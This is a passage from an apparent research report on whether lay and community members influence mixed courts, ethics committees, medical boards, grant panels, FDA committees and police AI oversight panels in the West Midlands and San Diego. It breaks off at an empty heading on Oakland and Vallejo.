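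Still, the case bears out a prediction Hans made in 2012, that lay involvement would probably give judges some cover when a decision was unpopular. The public blamed the people it could identify with, whether or not they had decided anything. The citizen judge who spoke out wanted the law changed so that courts publish the vote count. According to 三立新聞網's *惡男當街殘殺妻子小姨子僅判無期 國民法官崩潰盼修法！新北地院回應了* (2026), the court replied that no single judge should bear responsibility for a joint decision and that deliberations must stay secret. Secrecy protects lay members who voted for an unpopular result, but it stops those who voted against it from saying so.

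### Córdoba

In the final votes that Bergoglio examined in Córdoba, more than three-quarters of verdicts were unanimous. Disagreement was still much more common there than in Germany and Sweden, where it was reported in 1 to 5 per cent of cases. This might suggest that lay members in Córdoba think more independently.

Most of the difference could come from the size of the bench rather than from unusually independent lay members. If each of the court's eight lay members independently disagreed with the professionals in 3 per cent of cases, at least one would disagree in about 22 per cent (1 − 0.97⁸), compared with 6 per cent on a bench with two lay members. Real lay members tend to doubt the same cases, so each must disagree in somewhat more than 3 per cent of cases to produce the votes Bergoglio counted.

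When panel members disagreed, the lay members tended to be more lenient than the professionals, as juries in the United States and South Korea also are. If the lay members had simply lacked competence, they would probably have disagreed in both directions.

### Does lay presence raise public trust?

Supporters of all three new systems expected them to increase trust in the courts. Hans explains that this is hard to test because lay judges have been around for so long in countries such as Germany that there is nothing to compare them with, and countries that introduce them usually change other things at the same time. Trust in the legal system rose modestly alongside Córdoba's reform, but it could have risen for other reasons. Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Hans found in 2023 that countries with lay participation score higher on democracy and civil liberties, especially if they use juries, but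 this may be because democracies are more willing to let citizens judge.

Taiwan's polls are a little more useful, because the Judicial Yuan surveyed the public before and after the courts opened. In June 2022, more than 82 per cent of people believed that the new system would improve the justice system (Taipei Times, 2022). In January 2025, after two years of trials, the figure was again over 82 per cent (TVBS News, *Official*, 2025). Confidence was high before any citizen had judged a case, and the trials did not change it much. The Judicial Yuan may learn more, since a committee must assess the system every year for six years (Global Taiwan Institute, *The Citizen Judge Act and Its Implications for Major Criminal Cases*, 2023).

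The evidence is better for people who serve. In a survey of more than 8,000 American jurors, 63 per cent said they thought more favourably of jury service afterwards. But few people serve in Taiwan, where 636 cases needed about 3,800 citizen judges from a population of 23 million, so a national rise in trust would have to come from people who only hear about the courts. Even that is uncertain in China, where 36 per cent of respondents in one public survey had never heard of people's assessors.

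The Netherlands has no lay judges in criminal cases, except in military courts. In 2022 its parliament asked for a study of other countries' systems, hoping that lay judges would improve confidence in the courts. *Lay justice in Western Europe* (Pivaty, Hübner and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on whether lay participation increases trust, most of which concerns American juries. It finds that people tend to like whatever system they know, and that the less they trust professional judges, the more they favour lay participation. Jurors often trust the courts more after serving, but those who have a bad experience can trust them less.

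Pivaty and colleagues also interviewed 17 Dutch citizens whose trust in the courts ranged from very low to very high. Some thought lay judges would increase their trust, some thought they would reduce it, and others could not say. Several associated professional judges with expertise and objectivity, and feared citizens would be emotional and easily led. Mixed panels were the most popular form of lay justice because a professional would be present, and some interviewees wanted the professional to have the deciding vote. Pivaty and colleagues warn that lay judges could reduce trust among people who now trust the courts a lot.

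Pivaty and colleagues suggest that lay judges might increase trust in three ways: by bringing court results closer to what the public wants, by showing people that the court takes citizens' views into account, and by leaving those who serve with a good impression. Lay members can change results only if they have influence. To show that the court listens to citizens, they must at least appear to have influence, and without real influence that appearance can last only until the public looks closely.

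Experiments in other fields suggest that a panel's makeup alone can make its decisions seem more legitimate. Amanda Clayton, Diana O'Brien and Jennifer Piscopo (2019) had Americans read about a committee of eight legislators that had decided on penalties for sexual harassment. Readers considered the decision more legitimate when half of the committee were women than when all were men. The difference was larger when the decision went against women's interests, even though the women on the committee had evidently not secured the result that most women would want.

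Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) ran an experiment in which they set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the researchers fixed the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some not at all. Students who spoke too late still thought the procedure fairer than students with no say did, but less fair than those who spoke in time did. These students spoke for themselves, which may matter more to people than having a stranger speak on their behalf.

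Neither experiment told people afterwards that the members who resembled them had been ignored. The Taiwanese case comes closest to that situation, and people there were angry at the court and sympathized with the citizen judge who spoke out. However, the case was extreme, involving two deaths and a grieving family on television. Hans notes that a single controversial verdict can damage support for a new jury system, which rarely happens in countries where juries are long established. But Uruguay abolished its jury system after more than 50 years, when a jury acquitted a prominent businessman.

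The Dutch interviews also suggest that people would react differently to learning that lay judges nearly always follow the professional. Someone who trusts professional judges and worries about emotional amateurs might be relieved, while someone who wants lay judges because the professionals seem remote or biased would feel cheated. A court whose lay members have little influence may therefore keep the confidence of people who already trusted it and lose the people it was trying to win over.

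Researchers could test inexpensively whether lay members make a verdict seem more legitimate, and whether that depends on their appearing to influence the outcome. They could show four groups the same criminal verdict but describe the court differently. The first group would read that three professional judges reached the verdict, and the second that a mixed court did. The third would read that it came from a mixed court whose lay members had agreed with the professional in 99 of their last 100 cases. The fourth would read that the lay members had outvoted the professional. The researchers would need to ask beforehand how much each person trusted judges, since some readers' relief could otherwise cancel out others' anger.

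## Do lay members of ethics committees, licensing boards and grant panels fare any better?

Bodies that oversee AI mostly review technical plans and products, so their closest precedents are not courts but research ethics committees, medical licensing boards, grant panels and drug advisory committees. Lay members usually hold fewer seats on these bodies than on a mixed court. An American ethics committee may have only one lay member, and a drug advisory committee usually has two among about fifteen members. But researchers can see far more of what happens on them than in courts. Drug advisory committees publish transcripts, some ethics committees have let researchers tape their meetings, and one American research funder asks reviewers for a score before and after the panel meets.

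### Who speaks on a research ethics committee

A research ethics committee decides whether a study on human beings may go ahead, and can require changes first. American rules require at least five members. One must have mainly nonscientific concerns and one must have no connection with the institution (Klitzman 2012, *Institutional Review Board Community Members*). But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has decided that the same person can meet both requirements. Committees tend to call all these people community members.

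A committee assigns each study to a few members, who read it closely and lead the discussion. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, taped 17 meetings that community members attended at large medical research centres, and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Community members were seldom the lead reviewer and felt hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they took less part than other members did and were more likely to raise confidentiality. They played a markedly greater role when somebody else was reviewing the study, and then focused more than others did on what the researchers would tell people before asking for their consent.

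Community members were therefore quietest when the committee expected them to judge a whole study, including its science, and most active when they could choose their subject. Similarly, lay judges in the labour courts spoke up about workplaces and left the law to the professional judge.

Most scientists on these committees are quiet too. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Silent Majority*, studied meetings at eight of the 25 American medical centres with the most NIH funding. The chair and the lead reviewer contributed a great deal to each discussion, and the other members contributed little. Like lay members, scientists may have little to say about a study outside their field, such as a heart surgeon reviewing a schizophrenia study. Experts also sometimes vote on things they know nothing about. *Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification (switch)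 in Germany* quotes a voting member of a German committee on prescription medicines who complained about having to decide on drugs for snakes and fish: "I have no idea what to vote for." Members of that committee wanted to hear from patients, but thought the scientific discussions too difficult for a patient representative.

Klitzman's interviews contain some evidence that community members not only speak but also influence decisions. One chair said that the committee gave extra weight to their opinions when deciding whether to postpone a study, and that an unclear consent form was enough to postpone one. The doctors on the committee knew that they could not read a form the way a patient would. The same chair thought that other committees at the institution gave their community members less power, so this committee may not be typical.

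*Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* describes a survey of the NIH's own ethics committees, which 25 of the 28 nonscientist members answered. Nearly three-quarters of them thought that reviewing the consent document was their primary duty. Lay members can help with consent forms without knowing any science, but this focus keeps them away from the value judgments on which they should have the most say, such as whether a possible benefit to future patients justifies a 2 per cent risk of liver damage to volunteers.

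### Whom community members represent

Klitzman interviewed 46 people from 34 American institutions for about two hours each between 2007 and 2009. Most were committee chairs or administrators, and only one of the seven ordinary members was recruited as a nonscientist. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how chairs and administrators see community members than of how community members see themselves.

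Many interviewees did not know who community members were supposed to be or whom they should represent. One committee's community members included a medical malpractice lawyer and a retired director of research. Another had previously run the committee's administration and now worked for a company whose studies the committee reviewed. One chair was pleased that ministers on the committee had praised its studies in church and helped to recruit participants. Klitzman objects that this is not what the rules intend and could create a conflict of interest. In this role, the ministers also served almost entirely to legitimate the committee's work to their congregations.

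In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining an ethics committee in Louisiana to represent the public after more than 50 years as a research scientist, including 25 as a scientific member of ethics committees. A retired professor of medicine is unlikely to defer to the scientists for lack of knowledge, but will also tend to see a study as they do, just as a well-educated lay judge of 60 often sees a burglary as the professional judge does.

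Other community members do feel outranked. In a 2003 survey by Sengupta and Lo, which Klitzman cites, 88 per cent of 32 lay members from 11 committees had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists. They had served for 8.4 years on average, so some may have said yes because of a single bad meeting. But people who felt intimidated at every meeting had probably left before the survey. Committees struggle to keep their community members, according to both Klitzman's interviewees and the 84 committee chairs in *Professional and academic profile of the Brazilian research ethics committees*.

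Education did not protect the members in Sengupta and Lo's survey, 72 per cent of whom held advanced degrees. As in the courts, the problem seems to be having less of the particular knowledge that the panel values. According to Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect*, they asked for more training and more lay colleagues, and did not want tasks that required an education they lacked.

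The topics lay members raise most may not be the ones they care about most. In Lidz and colleagues' recordings, community members raised confidentiality more than other reviewers did. But when William Rothstein and a colleague surveyed committee members, those from outside the institution were less likely than others to call protecting confidentiality very important to them personally. The members in the two studies may have differed. Or community members may raise confidentiality because they can discuss it without knowing any medicine. If so, the topics they raise show where they feel competent but little about what they value.

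Relias Media's *Nurses can add ethical focus to IRB deliberations* reports Rothstein's conclusion that committees should worry less about outside members and recruit more nurses. Nurses know both patients and medicine, so they resemble the expert lay judges on a youth court. But a nurse who works for the hospital is reviewing her employer's research, which the rule about outside members is meant to guard against.

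The University of Utah has instead tried an ethics panel, Panel C, made up of outside community members without scientific training (CARE-Q, 2025). They review consent forms and judge studies that raise particular concerns for a community, and they don't have to contradict a professor of medicine on their own panel. To learn how much this matters, the university could give some studies to both Panel C and an ordinary committee and compare the changes each asked the researchers to make.

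### Public members of medical boards

Medical boards license and discipline doctors. They include lay people, usually called public members, because doctors may protect their colleagues when judging them. *Regulatory tasks of national medical associations* notes that public members are a minority on almost every board. According to *Organizational Professionalism* (2025), they hold about 24 per cent of the seats in the United States, 3 of 12 in Canada, 5 of 10 in the United Kingdom and none of 29 in Iran. On most boards, then, public members can win a vote only with the support of several doctors.

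The closest look at public members comes from the sociologist Ruth Horowitz, who served as one on medical boards and combined that experience with research in *In the Public Interest* (2013). Horowitz describes members who arrive with different agendas and unequal resources, and non-physicians who struggle to balance the interests of everyone involved in a case. Being in the room allowed Horowitz to notice hesitations that a survey would miss. But a sociologist who studies boards is probably a more confident public member than most, so others may struggle more than this account suggests.

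In a 2010 statistical study of American medical licensing boards between 1993 and 2003, Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen reported that public oversight made no detectable difference to how often boards disciplined doctors. They found that larger boards, boards with more staff and boards with more independence from the state government disciplined doctors more often.

One explanation is that public members defer to the doctors. Another is that they agree with them, since anyone can see why a doctor who sold opioid prescriptions should be disciplined. The importance of staff suggests a third explanation, that a board can only punish misconduct somebody has investigated, so a board with too few investigators will discipline few doctors whoever sits on it. This is also agenda control, but the budget sets the limit instead of a presiding judge.

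A total could also hide an effect of public members. They might be harsher than doctors towards a surgeon who molested a patient but more forgiving about poor record-keeping, and the two effects could cancel out. Something similar happened when women joined English juries and convictions rose only for sex offences.

Severe discipline is also so rare that public members could have a real effect that the records don't reveal. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* (2023) reports that boards discipline about 0.5 per cent of American doctors in a year, and take severe measures, such as revoking a licence, against roughly 0.1 per cent. A state with 10,000 doctors would therefore see about ten severe cases a year. Chance alone would move that number up or down by about three, so if public members' votes added one case a year, it would take decades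 of that state's records to detect the difference. The same paper reports that boards differ widely in how often they take severe action, and that some board characteristics are associated with higher rates. States that reform their boards after a scandal may add public members, staff and legal powers at once, which makes it hard to attribute any change to one of them.

### Patients and scientists scoring the same proposals

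The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) is an American non-profit that Congress authorised in 2010 to fund research comparing medical treatments. Two scientists, a patient and a "stakeholder" review each application. Stakeholders include practising doctors, insurers, hospital managers and people from industry, so only the patient reviewers are lay members in the usual sense. Carers and patient advocates also count as patient reviewers.

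All four reviewers score each application online from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The better-scoring half of applications go to a panel meeting, which has the same 2:1:1 ratio and a scientist as chair. Everyone on the panel then gives a final score. PCORI's staff use the results to recommend projects, and its board decides.

Patients and stakeholders supply two of the four scores that determine which applications the panel discusses, whereas German lay judges have no say in which charges go to trial. An application that both scientists rate 6 and both other reviewers rate 3 averages 4.5, the same as one that everybody rates as middling, so the panel may discuss it when the scientists alone would not have.

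In *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review*, Forsythe, Frank and colleagues analysed 1,312 applications to the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) from five funding rounds between 2013 and 2015. The reviewers were 254 scientists, 139 patients and 142 stakeholders. They discussed 663 applications, and PCORI funded 121. Before discussion, patients and stakeholders gave scores that were on average 0.7 points better than scientists' scores. After discussion, each group changed its overall scores on more than half of the applications, and the groups agreed more.

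The clearest figures on how far each group changed its scores come from an earlier round in 2013 with 173 reviewers. PCORI (2013) compared their scores before and after discussion and also surveyed them.

| | Scientists | Patients | Stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before discussion, 2013–15 (lower is better) | 4.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Scores that changed by more than 1 point, 2013 round | 48% | 50% | 57% |
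| Scores that changed by more than 2 points, 2013 round | 16% | 26% | 31% |
| Reviewers who agreed that others had influenced their final scores, 2013 round | 77% | 78% | 78% |

Patients and stakeholders changed their minds about as often as scientists, but made large changes nearly twice as often. The survey did not show this difference because reviewers were asked only whether others had influenced them, not how much, and about the same share of each group said yes. Most of what we know about lay judges comes from similar questions.

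The larger changes could also arise without deference. Suppose both scientists give an application a 5, the patient gives it a 2 and the stakeholder a 6, and all four settle on the average, 4.5. The patient has moved by 2.5 points, the stakeholder by 1.5 and each scientist by 0.5, although all four had the same influence on the result. This will happen often if two scientists tend to agree with each other more than a patient agrees with a stakeholder such as an insurer. Low status is also a poor explanation for why the stakeholders moved furthest, since they included doctors and managers.

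Members of any panel shift their views somewhat. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (2020) reports that reviewers' scores generally converge after discussion, but that some studies found discussion changed whether a proposal qualified for funding in only 10 to 13 per cent of cases.

Forsythe and colleagues also found that, of the initial ratings, the scientists' rating of technical merit (whether the study was well designed) best predicted the final scores of all three groups, including the patients. Patients and stakeholders did not have to rate technical merit beforehand, so many of them probably formed a view of it while listening to the scientists.

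A patient can have a good reason for giving technical merit so much weight, though this may look like a mixed court in which the professional's opinion decides the matter. *Researchers, Patients, and Stakeholders Evaluating Comparative-Effectiveness Research* (Forsythe, Frank and colleagues, 2018) quotes one patient reviewer as saying that "if you cannot perform the study then the money is poorly spent". The quotation comes from a set of 925 survey responses, in which reviewers of every type most often named technical merit as the critical factor. A patient who takes the scientists' word that a trial is too small to show anything, and marks it down for that reason, defers to them only on the facts.

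Deciding how much rigour to give up for a more important question is a value judgment, however, and the patients may have deferred to the scientists on it more than they needed to. In the 2013 round, 88 per cent of scientists called rigorous methods very important to their final scores, compared with 51 per cent of patients. If patients valued methods that much less, their final scores would probably have followed their own ratings of a study's usefulness more closely than they followed the scientists' ratings of its design. They did not, perhaps because the discussion changed the patients' priorities, or because "very important" means something different to someone who has run a trial.

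Patients and stakeholders also influenced the scientists. Each group's final scores, including the scientists', correlated with at least one initial rating from each of the other groups. Applications that patients initially thought could improve care were more likely to get funding, and the same was true for stakeholders and scientists. The patients' ratings may partly reflect strengths that the scientists would have found for themselves. But one scientist wrote that a patient's or stakeholder's view had "in many cases" changed the scientist's mind about a study's strengths. Judges in British employment tribunals, by contrast, remembered perhaps one such occasion in many years.

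In PCORI's first funding round, in 2012, 363 scientists scored 480 applications on their own, then 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 stakeholders reviewed the best of them together (Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues, 2014, *Engaging patients and stakeholders in research proposal review*). Only 13 of the final top 25 had been in the scientists' top 25, according to *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a 2018 systematic review. This change may not reflect greater lay influence, because the second stage also brought in new scientists and a discussion, and scientists disagree a great deal among themselves. The same review covers a Canadian competition in which eleven researchers ranked 32 proposals. If only two of them had reviewed the proposals, projects that the full group funded would have had a 9 to 60 per cent chance of missing out.

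Patients scored more harshly than scientists in that first PCORI round, but more leniently in the later rounds. Jurors and the lay members in Córdoba lean towards leniency, but patients shouldn't be expected to lean consistently one way. Only 21 patients took part in 2012, so a few strict ones could have produced the difference.

Most patients were content with how panels treated them. After the 2013 round, however, a reviewer described self-censorship by patients who felt "they didn't have a right to their opinion". Fourteen per cent of patients, about five people, strongly disagreed that scientists had been receptive to lay input, while no scientist did. Some of the five may have misread the scale, because a few patients also strongly disagreed with nearly every other favourable statement. In the later survey, fewer than ten patients and stakeholders complained that scientists dominated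 the discussion. PCORI's staff ran both surveys and analysed the scores. The surveys deserve more caution because they asked reviewers to rate PCORI's process, whereas the scores were part of reviewers' ordinary work of judging applications.

### Two votes on a drug committee

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve certain drugs. The law requires a consumer representative on these committees, and since 1991 the FDA has also appointed a patient representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that almost all of the 234 meetings that ended in a vote between 2013 and 2022 included both.

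Two votes rarely decide the outcome on an FDA advisory committee. In the 88 meetings covered by *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, the median committee had 15 members. If 13 of them are experts, the two representatives can reverse the experts' majority only when the experts split seven to six and both representatives side with the six. Close votes do happen, and three of the 88 meetings ended in a tie.

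Members vote publicly and then explain their votes, so it would be easy to find out how often the representatives disagree with the experts. But the main studies of these votes do not separate the representatives from the other members. Daval and colleagues followed the committees' votes from 2010 to 2021 in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), and acknowledge that they did not account for the effect of nonexpert members. The study of the 88 meetings compared permanent members with temporary ones. Kanter and Mankowitz examined the representatives' links to industry but left their votes as a separate question.

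The FDA's medical device panels offer indirect evidence. In *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022) analysed 49 meetings held between 2011 and 2016, comparing doctors with statisticians and with other experts such as engineers, epidemiologists and bioethicists. The other experts spoke about 210 fewer words each than the doctors, against an average of about 1,250, but their odds of voting against approval were more than twice as high. Women also spoke less than men but were just as likely to oppose approval.

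None of these people were lay members, and because the other experts cast only 69 votes, the true difference could be small or very large. But the result suggests that silence is not always deference, and the same may be true of community members on ethics committees. Members who had attended more meetings were also more likely to vote against approval. In the German administrative courts, by contrast, longer service did not help lay judges to prevail, although voting against something is easier than winning an argument.

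Consumer representatives on the drug committees gain experience. The consumer seat was filled by 39 people at 224 meetings, an average of nearly six meetings each, while the patient seat was filled by 98 people at 233 meetings, an average of about 2.4 each.

The representatives' independence from the drug industry is less certain. Kanter and Mankowitz searched for advocacy groups in which the representatives were active and checked whether drug companies had funded those groups in the same year. At 38 per cent of meetings, at least one representative belonged to a group with such funding, and at 11 per cent the money came from the company whose drug was under review. These links often went undisclosed at the meetings. The figures are probably too low, since the researchers counted a group as unfunded if they could not identify its donors.

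A patient who helps run a charity for people with a rare disease may badly want a new drug whoever pays for the charity's conferences, so the money may not have changed any votes. But it affects how much the public can learn from a vote for approval. When the patient representative and the cardiologists agree, people are likely to assume they reached their opinions independently. If the drug's maker supports the representative's charity, the representative's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Similarly, the lay judges in Gothenburg were independent of the professional judge but not of their political parties' outlook.

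The FDA does not have to follow the committees, but it acted as the majority recommended after 85 per cent of the 88 meetings. Daval and colleagues found that when the two differed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval, and that it usually did not call the committee back before approving a drug the committee had rejected. It also consulted committees less often as the years passed. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (2026) interprets this as an agency using committees to gain public legitimacy while avoiding their scrutiny when it means to overrule them. If that is right, the experts on these committees, like the lay members, may be there partly to make the decision look legitimate.

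### What the records reveal

The bodies differ greatly in what they write down, and this limits what anyone can learn about their lay members.

| Body | Lay seats | Views before discussion | Discussion | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German criminal court with lay judges | 2 of 3 to 2 of 5 | Not recorded | Secret | Secret |
| American ethics committee | At least 1 | Comments by the assigned reviewers | Minutes, and tapes where a committee allows them | Totals, without names |
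| American medical board | About a quarter | Not usually recorded | Varies by state | Varies by state |
| PCORI grant panel | A quarter patients, a quarter stakeholders | Assigned reviewers' scores | Not published | Every member's score |
| FDA drug committee | About 2 of 15 | Not recorded | Public transcript | Every member's vote, by name, with reasons |

PCORI's final scores show patients and scientists in close agreement, but its earlier scores show that the groups began apart and that scientists changed their scores nearly as often as patients did. A high rate of final agreement can therefore follow a good deal of initial disagreement in which both sides gave way. Court records, like final scores alone, don't show whether lay and professional judges agreed from the start. The PCORI scores do not prove that German lay and professional judges also begin apart, because most criminal cases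 are clearer than most grant applications.

FDA committees split far more often than mixed courts. Kanter and Mankowitz cite a figure of at least 60 per cent for the share of FDA committee votes that are not unanimous, against the 1 to 5 per cent of cases reported for German and Swedish courts. Much of the difference comes from the size of the committees, as it did in Córdoba. If each of 15 members independently departed from the majority only 6 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of votes would be split. The committees also face harder questions, since the FDA tends to call them when the evidence on a drug is complex. No rule or custom pushes members towards a single verdict that one of them must then defend in writing.

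Recording each vote also has limits, because a reluctant yes counts the same as an enthusiastic one. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (2025) examined transcripts from the cancer drug committee for members who said they had struggled to choose between yes and no. A patient representative who gave way to the oncologists at the last minute would appear in the tally as having agreed with them. Scoring twice on PCORI's nine-point scale would have shown the change.

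## Which AI oversight bodies have lay or community members, and what can they decide?

Among the best-known AI oversight bodies, those with community members can only give advice, and the few that make binding decisions consist of experts and public figures. Most of the community seats are on local bodies that review police technology, such as licence plate readers, facial recognition and software that predicts who will offend.

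Many of these bodies are not strictly mixed panels, because the professionals don't sit on them. In San Diego and Oakland, volunteers review technology the police want to use, and the elected city council decides. The West Midlands committee in England is closer to a mixed panel, since police representatives, academics and lay people discuss each project together.

### West Midlands Police

West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, has a laboratory where data scientists build predictive tools. A data ethics committee has advised on their projects since 2019. The elected police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force, set up the committee, appointed its chair and supplies its staff. The committee's members are police representatives, people from the commissioner's office, academics from fields such as law and computer science, and lay members, according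 to *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024).

The committee meets every three months. The laboratory sends briefing papers and presents its projects, usually with an officer who explains how the police would use them. The committee then discusses each project without the laboratory's staff and makes one of six recommendations. It can advise the police to approve a project, approve it with minor changes, approve it with major changes, or reject it. It can also ask for more information or, for a tool already in use, advise the police to continue or change what they are doing. The chief constable makes the final decision. The commissioner's office publishes most papers and minutes, but the minutes are summaries that refer to speakers as "a member", so readers can't tell whether a lay member objected.

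The study by Oswald and colleagues used interviews with ten committee members, six people from the police and the laboratory, and ten representatives of local community groups. Marion Oswald chairs the committee, but other researchers did the interviews and analysis, according to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible*. The study's strongest evidence of the committee's influence comes from police staff and documents, because these sources are less likely to be biased in the committee's favour.

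The Most Serious Violence project was meant to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence in the next two years. The developers told the committee that the predictions were 54 per cent accurate. The committee repeatedly said this was not good enough, and the police shelved the project partly for that reason. They had also found a coding error, and the true figure was much lower. The committee also objected to a tool that forecasts which known offenders will turn to more harmful crime, because it used records of police searches that had found nothing. According to the briefing papers, the laboratory removed those records.

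Members sometimes claimed influence that the documents don't support. One said the committee had persuaded the laboratory to build the same tool using data only on people who had been charged, and not on uncharged suspects. But the documents suggest that the tool had never included uncharged suspects, and someone from the laboratory described leaving them out as the laboratory's own choice. An internal evaluation in 2022 recommended adding them, and the committee was still questioning the idea in June 2024.

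The committee probably also has influence that the minutes don't record. Oswald and colleagues found that the laboratory now anticipates the committee's concerns when it plans a project, much as a presiding judge might soften a sentence before the lay judges object. One police interviewee complained that finished tools were sitting unused while staff waited for permission, though the committee has no power to give or refuse it.

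The committee seems to have missed some technical problems. When the laboratory tested the offender tool on data from 2021 and 2022, it was 92 per cent accurate. It correctly flagged 75 per cent of the offenders who went on to commit highly harmful crimes and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of those who did not. But only 38 per cent of the people it flagged went on to commit such crimes. These figures imply that about 5 per cent of all offenders committed them, so a tool that never flagged anybody would have been about 95 per cent accurate. The laboratory reported that the share of correct flags had fallen, but the minutes contain no comment from the committee on this.

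The study has less information about the lay members. One committee member thought that most of the others were not rooted in the communities of the West Midlands. The ten community representatives were not involved in the committee, and most had never heard of it. The committee has recruited statisticians and data scientists to help with the technical papers, and one member said that, as a result, "I don't need to understand some of the technical stuff anymore."

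In December 2024, West Midlands Police and the police and crime commissioner's office told the force's ethics committee that they wanted to widen its remit and make its advice a formal part of their governance (West Midlands Police Ethics Committee, 2025, minutes). The committee has since been renamed. In the *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*, the panel writes that new terms of reference have strengthened its independence, but the only new member it names is the commissioner's chief executive.

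The annual report gives several examples of advice that the police took. When the police planned to use an AI chatbot to answer calls to 101, the non-emergency number, panel members raised concerns. The police then made the bot tell callers it was not a person, and let callers bypass it to speak to a person. The panel also advised against treating children as criminals for having indecent images of themselves, and the officer presenting the project accepted this. The panel chose these examples itself. Oswald and colleagues found that no public document systematically recorded whether the police followed each recommendation.

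The government announced in November 2025 that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028. Because the panel has no budget or legal existence of its own, its future depends on whoever takes over the commissioner's role.

### San Diego

San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board grew out of a dispute about streetlights. About a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors that would report on traffic and parking. The police later realised that the lights contained cameras, and in 2018 began using the footage to solve crimes. Civil rights groups and technology experts campaigned against this, and the cameras were turned off in 2020. This history comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA, a group that works with immigrants and refugees and took part in the campaign.

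Under the city ordinance that created it, San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board has nine unpaid members, at least six of whom must live in the city. The mayor appoints them and the council confirms them. Some seats are for professionals, including an auditor, a computer specialist and a privacy or civil rights lawyer, and at least three are for people from organisations that focus on equity, according to KPBS's *San Diego council president calls for nominations to Privacy Advisory Board* (2024). Recent appointments listed in Inside San Diego's *From the City Council* include a former security analyst and a manager of voter programmes at a community organisation. Most members are lay people in policing matters, but several know more than the police about data security.

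In June 2023 San Diego's privacy board advised the city council to reject a police plan for new streetlight cameras with licence plate readers, which use AI to build a searchable record of passing vehicles. The members present voted unanimously, but OB Rag's *San Diego’s Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023) reports that two absent members had drafted an opinion in favour of the plan, so the board was less united than the vote suggests. The city installed 500 of the cameras anyway, with plate readers from Flock Safety.

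The following year the board stopped meeting for a time. More than half of its seats were empty, and KPBS (2024) found that it had been unable to meet since May because the mayor had not sent the council any nominees. In July the council filled three seats itself. A mayor who dislikes a board's advice can therefore stop it from meeting by not nominating members, though there is no evidence that this was the mayor's motive.

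By law, San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board must consider every year whether each technology's benefits outweigh its costs, whether civil rights are safe, and whether the police should continue, stop or change their use of it. In November 2025 the board advised the council to stop the use of license plate readers until the police met several conditions. *PAB Review and Recommendation* (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2025) gives the board's reasons. The minutes show that all seven sitting members attended and the vote was unanimous (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2026).

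The board wanted a written statement from Flock that nobody outside the police had accessed the data, beyond what the police had already reported. It also wanted a qualified person to read Flock's security audits, since nobody at the city seemed to be doing so, and a proper answer to residents' complaints. The members found the costs and benefits hardest to judge, because there was little historical data and a technology's effect on crime is complicated to work out. They asked the police to put their figures in context. For example, the police had reported that the readers assisted in 11 homicide cases, and the board asked how many homicides there were in a year.

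The request for a statement from Flock soon looked well founded. Early in 2026, police in Mountain View, another Californian city, discovered that Flock had switched on a setting that gave federal agencies access to the city's data, according to recommendations published by the City of Berkeley (2026). Mountain View shut down its cameras and ended the contract. This was the kind of failure the board had wanted the police in San Diego to rule out, though it doesn't show that anyone misused San Diego's data.

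A week after receiving the board's advice, the council's public safety committee voted unanimously to ignore it (KPBS, 2025). In December the full council heard more than 100 speakers and let the police keep using 54 technologies, including the plate readers (Axios, *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use*, 2025). Five council members supported the policy on plate readers, two opposed it and one abstained (Times of San Diego, *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition*, 2025).

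That same month the city acquired Flock Nova, a platform that combines police data from sources such as plate readers and emergency calls. Nobody told the board, the council or the public. Officials considered the platform exempt from review because it analysed data from technology the city had already approved. In Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026), the board's chair, Tim Blood, did not challenge the exemption but wanted members to hear about such contracts before the city signs them. He said the members are volunteers and don't know what the city is buying. The police said they were not using the platform.

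In November 2026 the San Diego City Council reversed itself and voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the Flock contract. Several members had changed their positions around the time it emerged that an officer might have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) also mentions growing concerns about privacy and police abuse.

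The council went further than the board had advised a year earlier, which was only to pause until the police met its conditions. The board may have helped change the council's vote by putting the problems on record. But the coalition's campaign, a national backlash against Flock and the allegation against the officer are at least as likely to have changed it. The council had rejected much the same advice before those pressures grew.

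### Oakland and Vallejo

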